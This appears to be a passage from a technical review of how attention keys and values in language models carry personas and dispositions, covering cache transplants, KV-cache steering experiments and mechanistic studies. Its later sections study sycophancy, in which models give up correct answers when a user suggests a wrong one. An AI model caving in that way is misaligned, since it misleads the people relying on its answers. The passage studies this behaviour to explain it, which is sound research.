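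The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of the persona, because the two ordinary runs produced different answers. At a given step, one might have been at "sorry" and the other at "starter", so their keys and values would have differed there even if both runs had used the same system prompt.

Values also tend to differ more than keys between any two tokens. *KVCapsule* (2026) compared different tokens within the same inputs to a model that handles images and text. The average cosine similarity was 0.87 for keys and 0.40 for values at layer 10, and 0.66 and 0.30 at layer 20. Subtracted from 1, the layer 20 figures become 0.34 and 0.70, not far from Sun and colleagues' 0.38 and 0.89, although no persona changed. In Llama2-7b-chat, a text-only model, *Homogeneous Keys, Heterogeneous Values* (2025) found that the average correlation between neighbouring tokens was more than 0.7 for keys and less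 than 0.4 for values. We would therefore expect a larger gap for values even without any difference in persona. But because the models differ and the measures differ slightly, we can't use these results to work out how much of the persona gap is due to wording.

In layers that the researchers did not overwrite, the cosine gap also failed to reflect the change of persona. After the middle-layer swap, the model wrote like Priya, but the values it computed in layers 21 to 31 had a gap of only 0.13. If a persona can change this much while the value gap stays this small, a gap of 0.89 is poor evidence about what carries the persona.

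### A shared component can hide differences between keys

The cosine similarity of 0.62 may also overstate how alike the keys are for attention. As the algebra showed, adding the same vector to every key does not change the attention weights, but cosine similarity includes this shared component.

Suppose the nurse run has the key $(3,1,0)$ for token A and $(3,0,1)$ for token B, and the Priya run swaps them. The query is $(1,2,0)$ in both runs, and for simplicity the scores are not scaled. In the nurse run, A scores 5 and B scores 3, so A gets a weight of 0.881 and B gets 0.119. In the Priya run the weights are reversed. Yet each key has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its counterpart in the other run, because the shared 3 makes up most of its length. Without the 3, the similarity would be 0, but each run's attention weights would not change.

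Keys that otherwise have nothing in common would have a similarity of 0.62 if their shared component were only about 1.3 times as long as the rest of each key. Real keys do seem to have large shared components. *KeyDiff* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that most keys point in nearly the same direction as their head's average key. In Llama-3.2-3B, keys that differed more from the others also received more attention, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.94 across layers. A cosine between whole keys therefore mostly reflects the shared component, which has the least effect on where the model attends.

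Other work confirms that the keys' shared component can be removed or changed without affecting attention. *SageBwd* (2026), a method for training with low-precision attention, subtracts the average key before rounding the keys and needs no correction afterwards, although subtracting the average query does require one. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) changed the constant that some models add to every key, setting it as high as 10. In three of the models tested, the final hidden states stayed the same to within 0.00001, but they were very sensitive to changes in the corresponding constants for queries and values.

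In Llama, rotary position embedding prevents the keys' shared component from cancelling completely. *TriAttention* (2026) found that keys in most heads cluster around a non-zero centre before the rotation. The rotation turns that centre by a different angle at each position, so its contribution to the attention scores depends on distance. That contribution still doesn't depend on which word is at the position, so it can make two personas' keys look similar even if they select different words.

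Values have a shared component too. *Exclusive Self Attention* (2026) found that, in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the values within a text tend to be positively correlated. But a component shared by all values does reach the head's output, so it is reasonable for a similarity measure to count it.

A shared component therefore probably inflates the key similarity that Sun and colleagues measured, though nobody has shown by how much. Subtracting each head's average key from the saved keys and recomputing the cosines would give an estimate.

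A fairly small difference between keys can also have a large effect. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) replaced keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B with the most similar ones from a bank of 6,000 that the model had produced in other contexts. The substitutes had a cosine similarity of 0.826 to the real keys, and the resulting attention scores correlated at 0.892 with the normal ones. The model correctly answered 66.5% of 200 questions about short passages with its own keys and none with the substitutes, compared with 18% when the answer was missing from the passage. The test measured fact retrieval, and the substitution evidently damaged the model's reading in general. Still, the keys in the nurse and Priya runs differed more than these did, so their gap of 0.38 is no reason to think that swapping them had little effect.

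Sun and colleagues describe their cosine analysis as correlational and leave separate tests of keys and values to future work. Those tests would best start with the version that has identical answer tokens, because in the main experiment, copying only Priya's values would often pair the value of one word with the key of another. Any change in behaviour could then come from that mismatch.

### Editing the memory of earlier turns

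A persona can also develop during a conversation without a system prompt that asks for it. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report a small experiment on such a case. A user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B into a persona called Aura, which claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin study how the model keeps up this persona from one answer to the next.

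They used the assistant axis, a direction in the residual stream that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had found it earlier in 2026 by asking models to play 275 roles and looking for the direction along which the models' activations varied most. Roles such as teacher and librarian lie towards one end, and ghost and demon towards the other.

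In a preliminary test, Beckmann and Butlin kept the model near the assistant end while it wrote its answers. Its activations at the user's tokens hardly changed, so the persona apparently wasn't active while the model processed the user's messages. They suspected the model recovers the persona by attending to its own earlier answers.

To test this, they let the model process a whole Aura conversation and then edited the cache. They shifted the entries by about 15% along the assistant axis in layers 32 to 47, and only at tokens the assistant had written. The text of the conversation stayed the same. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. On 12 further questions, with ten answers to each, the edit lowered a judge model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale where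 0 is fully assistant and 9 is fully Aura.

Because the edit came after the model had processed the conversation, it could affect the answers only when new tokens attended to the changed entries. This makes the result better evidence that cached entries help maintain a persona than a similarity score would be, although it comes from one model and one conversation. The layers where the edit worked also roughly match the steering research that Beckmann and Butlin review, in which persona directions work best in the middle of a network.

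They edited the "KV entries" together and report no separate results for keys and values, so either could explain the change. The edited values may have passed on a more assistant-like state. Or the edited keys may have drawn less attention to Aura's earlier answers, so that the model fell back on its usual persona, in which it would also call itself a language model. Repeating the edit while keeping the original attention weights would show how much of the change came from the values alone.

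## Steering behaviour by editing cached keys or values

Steering adds a vector to the entries already in the cache or stretches them along chosen directions, whereas a cache transplant copies whole entries from another run. Steering can edit the keys alone or the values alone, which the transplants between models and personas did not do. Value edits have changed how models write code and how long they reason, while key edits have worked better for making models follow text in the prompt.

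### How to build a steering vector for the cache

Loos and Eberle note that researchers were already steering text in 2020 by updating cached keys and values, but this required gradients. Belitsky and colleagues use a simpler method, which they tested by making small models reason step by step.

They start with pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain a few solved examples followed by a new question. In the positive prompt, the examples include reasoning written by GPT-4o. In the negative prompt, they give only the answers. The researchers run the model on both prompts, save the keys and values of the last prompt token in every layer, and subtract the negative prompt's vectors from the positive prompt's. They then average the differences over $N$ pairs, so that whatever is peculiar to one question tends to cancel:

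$$S^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(k_n^+ - k_n^-\right), \qquad S^v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(v_n^+ - v_n^-\right).$$

To steer an answer, they let the model process a new prompt and then change the stored entries of one token:

$$k^* = k + c^k S^k, \qquad v^* = v + c^v S^v.$$

The numbers $c^k$ and $c^v$ set the strength of the edit separately for keys and values. An edited entry has no effect until a later token attends to it, so the researchers append a neutral token, such as a line break, and the model begins its answer from that token.

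Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first entry of a value pushes towards complying and the second towards refusing. If two pairs of prompts give value differences of $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.4, 0.4)$, the average difference is $(-0.5, 0.6)$. Adding this average at a strength of 2 to a stored value of $(1,0)$ gives $(0, 1.2)$, so the token now pushes towards refusing instead of complying.

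The more common method, activation steering, adds a vector to the residual stream at every new token. Its effects can build up across layers and tokens. Belitsky and colleagues argue that a cache edit avoids this build-up because the model never recomputes the stored entries.

### Longer reasoning, almost entirely through values

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, covering school mathematics, science, common sense and everyday physics. Steering raised accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, usually by a few percentage points. The largest gain was on the science questions, where Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. In a separate test on part of a harder mathematics benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.6%.

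Answer length is better evidence of a changed disposition than accuracy is, since a model can reason at length and still be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 156 tokens without steering, 175 when the prompt added "Let's think step by step", and 297 with the cache edit.

Belitsky and colleagues also built vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested them on SmolLM2-360M. For numbered steps, chains of cause and effect, and analogies, 90% to 95% of the answers had the intended structure. The rates for two less common formats were 35% and 15%. Many of the failures in the format with the 35% rate were loops that repeated the word "Strategy:", which the researchers attribute to steering too strongly.

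The method can edit both keys and values, but Belitsky and colleagues list a key strength of zero for 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception was Qwen2-0.5B on the common-sense questions, which had a key strength of 0.2 and whose accuracy fell from 47.4% to 46.0%. All 20 gains therefore came from editing values alone.

They did vary the key strength for one model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the science questions. Strengths between 0 and 0.4 made little difference, and the best accuracy was 56.4% at 0.3. The same model scored 55.0% in the main experiment, where only the values were edited. Changing the number of prompt pairs moved accuracy between 53.1% and 55.7%, so the 1.4-point gain from also editing keys could be noise. They tried value strengths from 1 to 10 but not 0, so the experiment doesn't show what editing keys alone would do.

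### Defensive code from edited values

Pustovit (2026) makes the strongest claim that steering works through values and not keys. The paper, *Knowledge Packs*, is mostly about storing facts as ready-made caches. In its steering experiment, the target behaviour is defensive coding (checking inputs and handling errors). Pustovit wrote 30 pairs of code examples, each with a careful and a sloppy version that shared the same structure and variable names, and computed the steering vector from the difference between their caches.

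Pustovit first edited keys and values together. At a strength of 1.0, only 27% of the outputs were syntactically valid. The next experiment added the vector only to the values. It used 15 coding tasks and a score from 0 to 9 that counts defensive patterns in the code.

| Strength of value edit | Qwen3-8B score | Llama-3.1-8B score | Qwen3-8B coherent | Llama-3.1-8B coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
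| 0 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.93 | 20% | 100% |
| 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 27% | 93% |
| 7.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 27% |

The best value edits kept every output coherent and raised the score on both models. But value edits can break the text too. On Qwen, increasing their strength from 2.0 to 3.0 made four fifths of the outputs incoherent.

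The gains are also modest. Over 15 tasks, a rise from 0.60 to 1.93 means about 20 additional defensive patterns. Putting the examples in the prompt as text raised the scores to 3.67 on Qwen and 3.80 on Llama, so the value edit achieved about 43% of the prompt's improvement on each model. A prompt supplies keys as well as values, but the remaining 57% does not necessarily come from the keys, since the value vector may only roughly reproduce what the prompt provides.

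Pustovit then edited one third of the layers at a time. On Qwen, editing only the middle third scored 1.93, the same as editing every layer. On Llama, it scored 2.27, compared with 2.47 for all layers. The unsteered Llama score was 1.47, so the middle layers produced 80% of the improvement. Pustovit reports 92%, which comes from dividing the raw scores. The late layers had almost no effect on either model. The early layers alone raised Qwen's score to 1.20, nearly half of the full improvement, so the effects of the three bands are not additive. The middle layers were also the most effective in the persona transplants.

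These edits may not be very specific to their targets. On Llama, a second vector, for well-documented code, raised the defensive score to 1.93, slightly more than the 1.87 that the defensive vector reached in the same test. Both vectors may have pushed Llama towards careful code in general. On Qwen, each vector had more effect on its own target. But the defensive vector reached only 1.27 on Qwen in this test, compared with 1.93 at the same strength in the main experiment, so scores on 15 tasks can vary considerably.

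### Why the key edit may have failed

These results leave open whether keys hold information about coding style or only addresses. The failed edit changed both keys and values, and Pustovit reports how coherent its outputs were, but not how defensive. Since the value edit was harmless at the same strength, the key edit probably caused the damage by disrupting attention.

Pustovit's own explanation is rotary position embedding, which applies to keys but not to values. Write $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$. If the last token of a positive prompt is at position $m$ and that of a negative prompt is at position $n$, the difference between their stored keys is

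$$R_m k^+ - R_n k^-.$$

Two keys that were identical before rotation differ afterwards by $(R_m - R_n)k$, which is zero only if their positions match. The pair of numbers that rotates fastest usually turns by one radian per token, so when the positions are three tokens apart, the difference in that pair is almost twice as long as the key's own part in that pair. A researcher could mistake this purely positional difference for a large difference in behaviour.

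Adding the vector at a third position causes another error, because the vector is then at the wrong angle to the new token's query. In the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, a three-token offset turns the edit by about 172 degrees, so an edit meant to increase attention reduces it. Rotation is harmless only if all the positions match, since $R_m k^+ - R_m k^-$ is the correct difference, rotated for position $m$. When they don't match, a researcher can undo each rotation, compute the average, and rotate the result for its new position.

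Careful code usually has more tokens than sloppy code, so corresponding tokens in Pustovit's pairs probably fell at different positions even though the pairs shared a structure. Belitsky and colleagues' prompts also end at different positions, because the positive ones contain worked reasoning and the negative ones don't. Caches normally store keys already rotated by position. If theirs did, their key vector partly reflected prompt length, which might explain why it had so little effect.

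The softmax then magnifies errors in the scores. An error of 4 in one token's score multiplies its weight relative to every other token by $e^4$, or about 55. In the two-token example, adding 4 to B's score raises its weight from 0.119 to 0.881. An error in a token's value changes the output only in proportion to that token's weight. When many keys have random errors, attention shifts to the tokens whose scores rise the most, whereas random errors in many values partly cancel.

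A strength of 1.0 is also not equivalent for keys and values. Belitsky and colleagues got their best results near 0.3 for keys and 6 for values, a twentyfold difference. Pustovit used a key strength of 1.0, two and a half times the highest that Belitsky and colleagues tried, though they edited only one token. A fair comparison would correct the rotation, find the best strength for keys and values separately, and measure both behaviour and coherence.

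### Key edits that make a model follow highlighted text

Other researchers have edited keys without destroying the text. In prompt highlighting, a user marks part of a prompt and the method makes the model attend to it more. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, do this by changing each marked token's key $k$ to roughly

$$k' = k + gPk,$$

where $g$ is a strength and $P$ is a projection, a matrix that keeps only the part of the key lying along certain directions. To find those directions, the researchers recorded the keys of answer tokens when the prompt asked a relevant question and when it asked an irrelevant one. They edited only the heads whose keys differed clearly between the two. The edit stretches a key along directions it already has, so it doesn't import a vector from another position.

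One test gives a model an old fact and a newer one that contradicts it, and measures whether the model uses the newer one. Editing the keys raised Qwen3-4B's score from 45.0 to 99.0. Another test, closer to a disposition, instructs the model to replace "he" and "she" with "they". Gemma3-4B mostly ignored this instruction, and the same edit raised its score from 41.3 to 81.5.

On the conflicting facts, random directions in the same heads raised Qwen3-4B's score to 95.0, which was most of the improvement that learned directions gave. A random projection keeps a similar share of most keys, so it probably amplifies whatever match already exists between query and key. When Li and colleagues applied random projections without selecting the heads, Qwen3-4B's score on the pronoun task fell from 93.1 to 42.0. For these edits, which heads are edited seems to matter at least as much as which directions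 are used.

*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of edit to values and compares keys and values directly. The task was to name a person's occupation from a highlighted biography.

| Edit | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Fluency score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.80% | 76.22% | 4.638 |
| Keys only | 92.38% | 89.62% | 4.134 |
| Values only | 82.44% | 79.16% | 4.666 |
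| Both | 92.36% | 89.12% | 4.116 |

Editing keys improved accuracy by about 13 points, and editing values by about 3. Only the key edit made the text less fluent. Ge and colleagues conclude that value steering reduces the loss of fluency from editing, but in this comparison adding it to the key edit lowered fluency slightly. On other tasks, the combination helped Gemma3-4B a little with pronouns but lowered Gemma3-12B's score on conflicting facts from 98.9 to 93.4.

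Ge and colleagues also measured how much keys and values differed between relevant and irrelevant questions. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, unlike in the Gemma models, values differed more than keys, yet editing the keys was far more effective in Qwen3-8B. The size of the difference in a vector is therefore a poor guide to how much editing that vector will change the answer, as the persona experiments also suggested.

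*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports a similar ranking for a broader behaviour, following instructions. Multiplying the cached keys by a constant consistently worked better than multiplying the cached values, although both improved on the unsteered model. The method includes a check against excessive steering, which may be why neither edit made the text incoherent.

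These results fit the algebra, in which a key edit can only change the mixture of values already in the context. That is enough when the prompt contains the instruction or fact the model should use. If nothing in the prompt asks for defensive code, there may be no useful value for attention to select, and the edit then has to supply one. Key edits may therefore have worked in one case and value edits in the other more because of what was in the prompt than because of where models generally store their dispositions.

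### Value edits that act like routing

Not every value edit changes what a token says to the rest of the model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the cached values of chosen tokens by a factor $m$, so that a model gives some instructions priority over others. In the head's output,

$$a_t\,(m v_t) = (m a_t)\,v_t.$$

Doubling a token's value vector keeps its direction and has the same effect on the head as doubling the attention weight on that token while leaving the other weights alone. If this edit changes behaviour, the result could equally support the claim that the model had been giving the instruction too little attention. This objection applies less to Pustovit's edits, which add a new vector and can change the direction of the values.

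Most steering research doesn't separate keys from values, because it edits the residual stream, from which the model computes both. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows why both can matter. It proves that, for one head and one query, changing an existing token's residual vector can reproduce the effect of adding a prompt token. The proof requires a direction that changes the token's attention score without changing its value.

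In the two-token example, adding a "refuse" token changed the output to $(0.468, 0.532)$. Editing A produces the same output if its value becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between "comply" and "refuse", and its score rises from 2 to 2.69, which doubles its weight before normalisation. Changing only the value gives $(0.440, 0.560)$, which is close. Changing only the score gives $(0.937, 0.063)$, which is further from refusal than the original output. A key change that is part of a successful edit can therefore have the opposite effect on its own.

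Zhu and Zhu also steered four models on five tasks, beginning at the last prompt token and stopping soon after. Steering only that token often gave much of the control that steering every token did. This fits Loos and Eberle's finding that the last prompt token was important for transplanting dispositions. But the edit can work even if no later token attends to that token's cached entry, because the model also predicts the first word of its answer from the edited residual vector, and that word influences the rest.

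### Steering refusal with the attention weights held fixed

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) separates the effects of routing and values on refusal, a behavioural disposition. The researchers added a refusal vector to the residual stream and checked which parts of attention the steering needed. At each step of the answer, they first ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights. They then ran it with steering on the same text but forced every layer to use the saved weights, so steering could still change the values but not which tokens the heads read.

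Holding the attention weights fixed made little difference to how well steering worked, and the researchers conclude that queries and keys are of minimal importance to it. Removing all of the steering vector's effects on the values weakened steering more. Of that reduction, 73.4% came from removing the vector's direct effect on the values, rather than changes that reached them through earlier layers.

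This is better evidence that values carry behaviour than Pustovit's failed key edit, because it involves refusal and does not corrupt the keys. But part of the result may follow from how activation steering works. Researchers often add the same vector to every token, which shifts all the keys in a layer by roughly the same amount. As the algebra showed, the softmax largely cancels such a shift, whereas a shift in all the values reaches the output. Such steering can therefore change routing mainly through the queries.

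The experiment also tested refusal that the researchers induced. When a model refuses a dangerous request on its own, its attention heads may first have to find the dangerous phrase, and a vector that pushes directly towards refusal can skip that step.

### What can steer a model and what the model uses

Later layers respond to what is in the residual stream, regardless of which component put it there. A value edit that adds the right direction can therefore produce defensive code even if the model normally produces such code through a different mechanism. Pustovit argues that no text could produce the edited cache. If so, the experiment shows how the model responds to a state it would never reach without intervention, which is weak evidence about how it normally works.

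Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a model encodes a behaviour. They searched for the best possible edit at a given place in the model. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as aligning the whole model, even though the usual evidence seemed to show where the behaviour was located. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

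*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had found a similar gap for facts. It compared the layers where a fact appeared to be stored, according to activation patching, with the layers where editing the weights best changed it. The patching results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success once the edited layer was taken into account.

The same caution applies to keys. For Gemma3-12B on the pronoun task, Ge and colleagues got the best results with a negative key strength, which shrinks the highlighted keys along the directions associated with relevance. If the model used those directions simply to decide what to attend to, shrinking the keys along them should have made it follow the instruction less.

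Removing the steering direction from a model that already shows the behaviour would better test how the model normally produces it. A researcher could ask a model for defensive code, remove the direction from the cached values, and see whether the model stops writing input checks. The same test on the keys would need directions computed without the rotation. If the model kept writing checks after the value edit but stopped after the key edit, it would depend on its keys for a behaviour that value edits can also produce.

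## Sycophantic answers that change with attention patterns

When training changes a model's disposition, the change may be in the attention patterns, the values or both. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested this for sycophancy by giving one version of a model the attention patterns of another while it still computed its own values. This transferred most of the difference in sycophancy between the two versions. It is the strongest evidence that attention patterns can carry a change in disposition, although the values carried part of the change too.

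### Giving up a correct answer

The model first answers a multiple-choice question correctly. The researchers then add a cue that favours a wrong option without real evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B". They call it caving if the model switches to that option. The caving rate is the percentage of questions answered correctly without the cue on which the model caves when the cue is added. The researchers used three other main types of cue: a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example that gives the same question a wrong label. Across models and cue types, caving rates ranged from 4% to 98%.

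A second measure, susceptibility, is how much the cue raises the probability of the suggested option. If the cue suggests B and raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.45, susceptibility is 0.35, even if the model still gives the correct answer. The attention swaps use this measure. Average susceptibility over many questions is a disposition by the definition used here, though a narrow one, because the model only has to produce a letter.

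### A few heads carry most of the cue's effect

To find the attention heads involved, Gupta and colleagues took questions on which the cue had switched a model's answer from correct to wrong. They replaced one head's output at the last prompt token with its output for the same question without the cue, and checked whether the correct answer returned. They then replaced the outputs of the eight most effective heads together on a separate set of switches. This reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 44% in Qwen-2.5-14B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% in the first three models. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test switches had also been used to select the heads.

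These heads are largely the same for all four types of cue. In the two models where the researchers selected heads using three types of cue and tested them on the fourth, the heads reversed 60% to 98% of the switches.

The researchers call some heads readers and others writers. A reader is a head whose largest attention weight, at the last prompt token, falls most often on the letter of the suggested option. A writer is a head that reverses many switches when reset, but usually attends most to something else. There is only thin evidence that readers pick up the cue and writers pass it on to the answer, as the names suggest. The researchers tested this only in Gemma-2-2b, where resetting three early readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when the writers were held at their cued outputs. Resetting three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, but only 3 with the writers held,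 so the writers relay the effects of other heads as well. The suggested letter also appears among the answer options, and a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose it.

A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its values. These experiments reset that output, so they locate the behaviour in certain heads but don't separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the values.

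### The heads' own weights explain little

The same researchers tested whether training had built caving into these heads. They copied the query and output weights of three readers and three writers from the pretrained Llama base model into Tulu-3-8B, a chat model that other developers trained from that base. Tulu then gave the suggested answer on 81% to 82% of the test prompts, compared with 80% before. Copying the weights that produce the heads' keys and values made no real difference either. But copying all of the first twelve layers from Tulu into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%.

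A copied head still receives its input from the model around it. The difference between the base and chat models therefore lies mostly in other weights, which presumably change what reaches these heads.

This change takes little training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. In chat format, the resulting model caved at least as often as the full fine-tuned model, which its developers had trained on 939,000 examples. Most of the base models also caved readily when given the questions as plain text. Assistant training seems to make an existing tendency show up in chat rather than create it.

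### Exchanging attention patterns between checkpoints

The developers of the open models Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B released checkpoints, or saved versions of each model, from successive stages of training. The last two stages are direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards for answers that a program can check. Gupta and colleagues compared the DPO and RL checkpoints of these two models and three larger ones. Susceptibility rose from the DPO checkpoint to the RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. In the four tests of Tulu-3-8B, it rose by 0.045 to 0.075.

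To find out whether routing explains the increase, they ran both checkpoints on the same prompts and recorded their attention patterns. They then reran one checkpoint, but in six middle layers they replaced every head's pattern, at every token, with the other checkpoint's pattern. The six layers lie just below the first layer with a reader head (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo). The rerun checkpoint computed everything else, including its values, with its own weights.

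They measured the result as a fraction $M$ of the original difference. If $S$ is susceptibility and the arrow points from the donor to the recipient,

$$M_\downarrow = \frac{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{RL}\leftarrow\text{DPO}}}{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}, \qquad M_\uparrow = \frac{S_{\text{DPO}\leftarrow\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}.$$

Suppose the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.40 and the RL checkpoint 0.46. If using the RL checkpoint's attention patterns raises the DPO checkpoint's susceptibility to 0.44, that closes two thirds of the gap, so $M_\uparrow$ is 0.67.

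For suggested-answer cues, giving the RL checkpoint the DPO checkpoint's attention patterns yielded fractions of 0.72 in Tulu (57 questions) and 0.61 in OLMo (54 questions). The reverse swap yielded 0.73 and 0.62. The RL patterns therefore produced most of the increase when moved into the DPO checkpoint, and the RL checkpoint lost most of the increase without them. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct after the swaps, so the swaps did not work by damaging the model.

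The donor's attention patterns also depend on what its lower layers compute. The swap therefore shows that the difference appears in how these six layers route information, but training may have caused that routing by changing something in the lower layers.

### The controls that failed

Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the six middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set that contained neither these layers nor the reader layers. The result in Tulu did not meet this requirement, because two random sets moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, about as much as the middle layers.

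Both of those sets happened to include layer 17, which holds Tulu's main writer head. When the researchers swapped the patterns of layer 17 alone, 0.68 and 0.64 of the difference moved. Swapping it together with the middle layers moved 0.88 and 0.89, far less than the sum of the two separate effects, so the same difference seems to pass through both places. For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that excluded the middle, reader and writer layers, and none moved as much as 0.3 of the difference in either direction.

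The second round of controls makes it unlikely that just any large swap of attention patterns would have had the same effect. It is weaker support than success in the first round would have been, because the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used to test it. A separate test on two new types of cue adds support. The checkpoints differed measurably in three of the four combinations of model and cue, and the swap moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference in those three.

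They also changed routing by multiplying the attention on the cue by a constant. They chose the constant so that the reader heads of one checkpoint would attend to the suggested letter as often as those of the other, without looking at how it affected the answers. Scaling attention in the six middle layers moved 0.97 and 0.99 of the difference in Tulu and 0.75 and 0.92 in OLMo. Scaling it in the reader heads alone moved nothing towards the donor in Tulu and less than half of the difference in OLMo. So the routing that matters is mostly outside the heads that the researchers identified as reading the cue.

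### Queries moved the most, and values moved some

Gupta and colleagues also swapped the queries, keys and values of the middle layers separately. For the value swap, they combined the donor's values with the recipient's attention patterns.

| Taken from the other checkpoint | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns (queries and keys) | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Queries only | 0.50 and 0.46 | 0.57 and 0.54 |
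| Keys only | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.22 and 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.38 and 0.33 | 0.21 and 0.28 |

Each pair again gives the two directions of the swap. The researchers state that the RL checkpoint is the recipient in the first direction for the full pattern swap, and they presumably keep this order for the separate shares.

Queries accounted for the largest share of the change in both models. In OLMo, swapping queries alone had nearly the same effect as swapping whole attention patterns. Keys came second in Tulu, not far ahead of values. In OLMo, keys and values were about equal, with keys ahead by 0.01 in one direction and values by 0.04 in the other. The results therefore support the claim that routing carries most of the change, but not that keys matter clearly more than values.

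The values had more effect than the researchers had predicted. They had expected the value swaps to give fractions below 0.3, which they classed as no transfer. In Tulu, both value swaps exceeded 0.3. In OLMo, both value swaps and both key swaps fell below 0.3, but all four confidence intervals excluded zero. The experiment therefore does not show that values play no part in sycophancy.

As the algebra for a single head showed, shares measured separately need not sum to the share measured jointly. In Tulu, with the RL checkpoint as recipient, the query and key shares sum to 0.95, but swapping both together gave a share of only 0.72. The shares also overlap across layers, since the donor's values at layer 15 partly depend on its routing in layers 10 to 14, and its queries at layer 15 partly depend on the values passed along in those earlier layers.

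The mismatch between one checkpoint's queries and the other's keys is probably small here, because the RL stage changed the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model by less than 0.1%, according to the researchers.

A toy example shows how queries could strengthen a cue while every key and value stays the same. Suppose a head attends to two options, with one-dimensional keys and no scaling. The suggested option has a key of 1 and the correct one has a key of 0.5. With a query of 2, the scores are 2 and 1, and the suggested option gets 73% of the attention. With a query of 3, the scores are 3 and 1.5, and it gets 82%.

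In Tulu, adding one fixed vector to the queries in each middle layer moved 0.51 and 0.50 of the difference, as much as swapping the actual queries. Each vector was the average change in the queries between the two checkpoints at the last prompt token, computed on a separate set of questions. In OLMo, the same method moved only 0.23 and 0.24, so most of the query effect there must vary with the question or involve other tokens.

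A transplant of the prompt's KV cache between these two Tulu checkpoints would miss this effect, leaving only the two smaller shares to compare.

### How a stated opinion becomes routing

Other studies trace how a cue affects a model whose weights stay the same. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) added a persuasive but wrong passage to factual multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3-8B, one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect on the answer. They copied that head's attention pattern from a run without the passage into the run with it, leaving the values unchanged. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.1 percentage points on average. Replacing the head's entire output raised it by 47.3 points, so restoring the attention pattern alone produced 89% as large an increase.

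They attribute this to the head's values, which copy whichever option the head attends to, so a persuasive passage only has to redirect its attention. This may also clarify the role of the writers in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. Gupta and colleagues point out that the head in layer 17 has the same position as the main writer in Llama-3.1-8B, and the two studies also found the same head in OLMo-2-7B. A head that looks like a writer because it attends to something other than the suggested letter may still work by attending to one option over another.

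Sun, Kong and colleagues then found that a single direction in the keys of the option tokens guides the head's attention. They strengthened it on each of the four options in turn, so an edit with no effect would produce the targeted option 25% of the time. Across four models, the key edit raised this to between 56% and 90% on the factual questions. A matching edit to the values left it at exactly 25%. This is weaker evidence against a role for values than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the direction for its effect on attention scores. Replacing one option's value with another's would probably change the answer, since the head copies the option it reads.

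A learned correction that changed only the keys of a few heads also reduced the models' disposition to be persuaded. It raised accuracy on questions with a persuasive passage by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved at least 95% of the answers that the models had got right without one.

The position of the cue may explain why keys matter so much in this study while queries matter most in the comparison of checkpoints. A token's key cannot reflect text that comes after it. Sun, Kong and colleagues put the persuasive passage before the options, so it could change the options' keys. Gupta and colleagues put the cue just before the instruction to answer, which appears to come after the options in their format. If so, the options' keys could not reflect the cue, but the queries of the last prompt token could. The studies also differ in that one changes the text and the other changes the weights.

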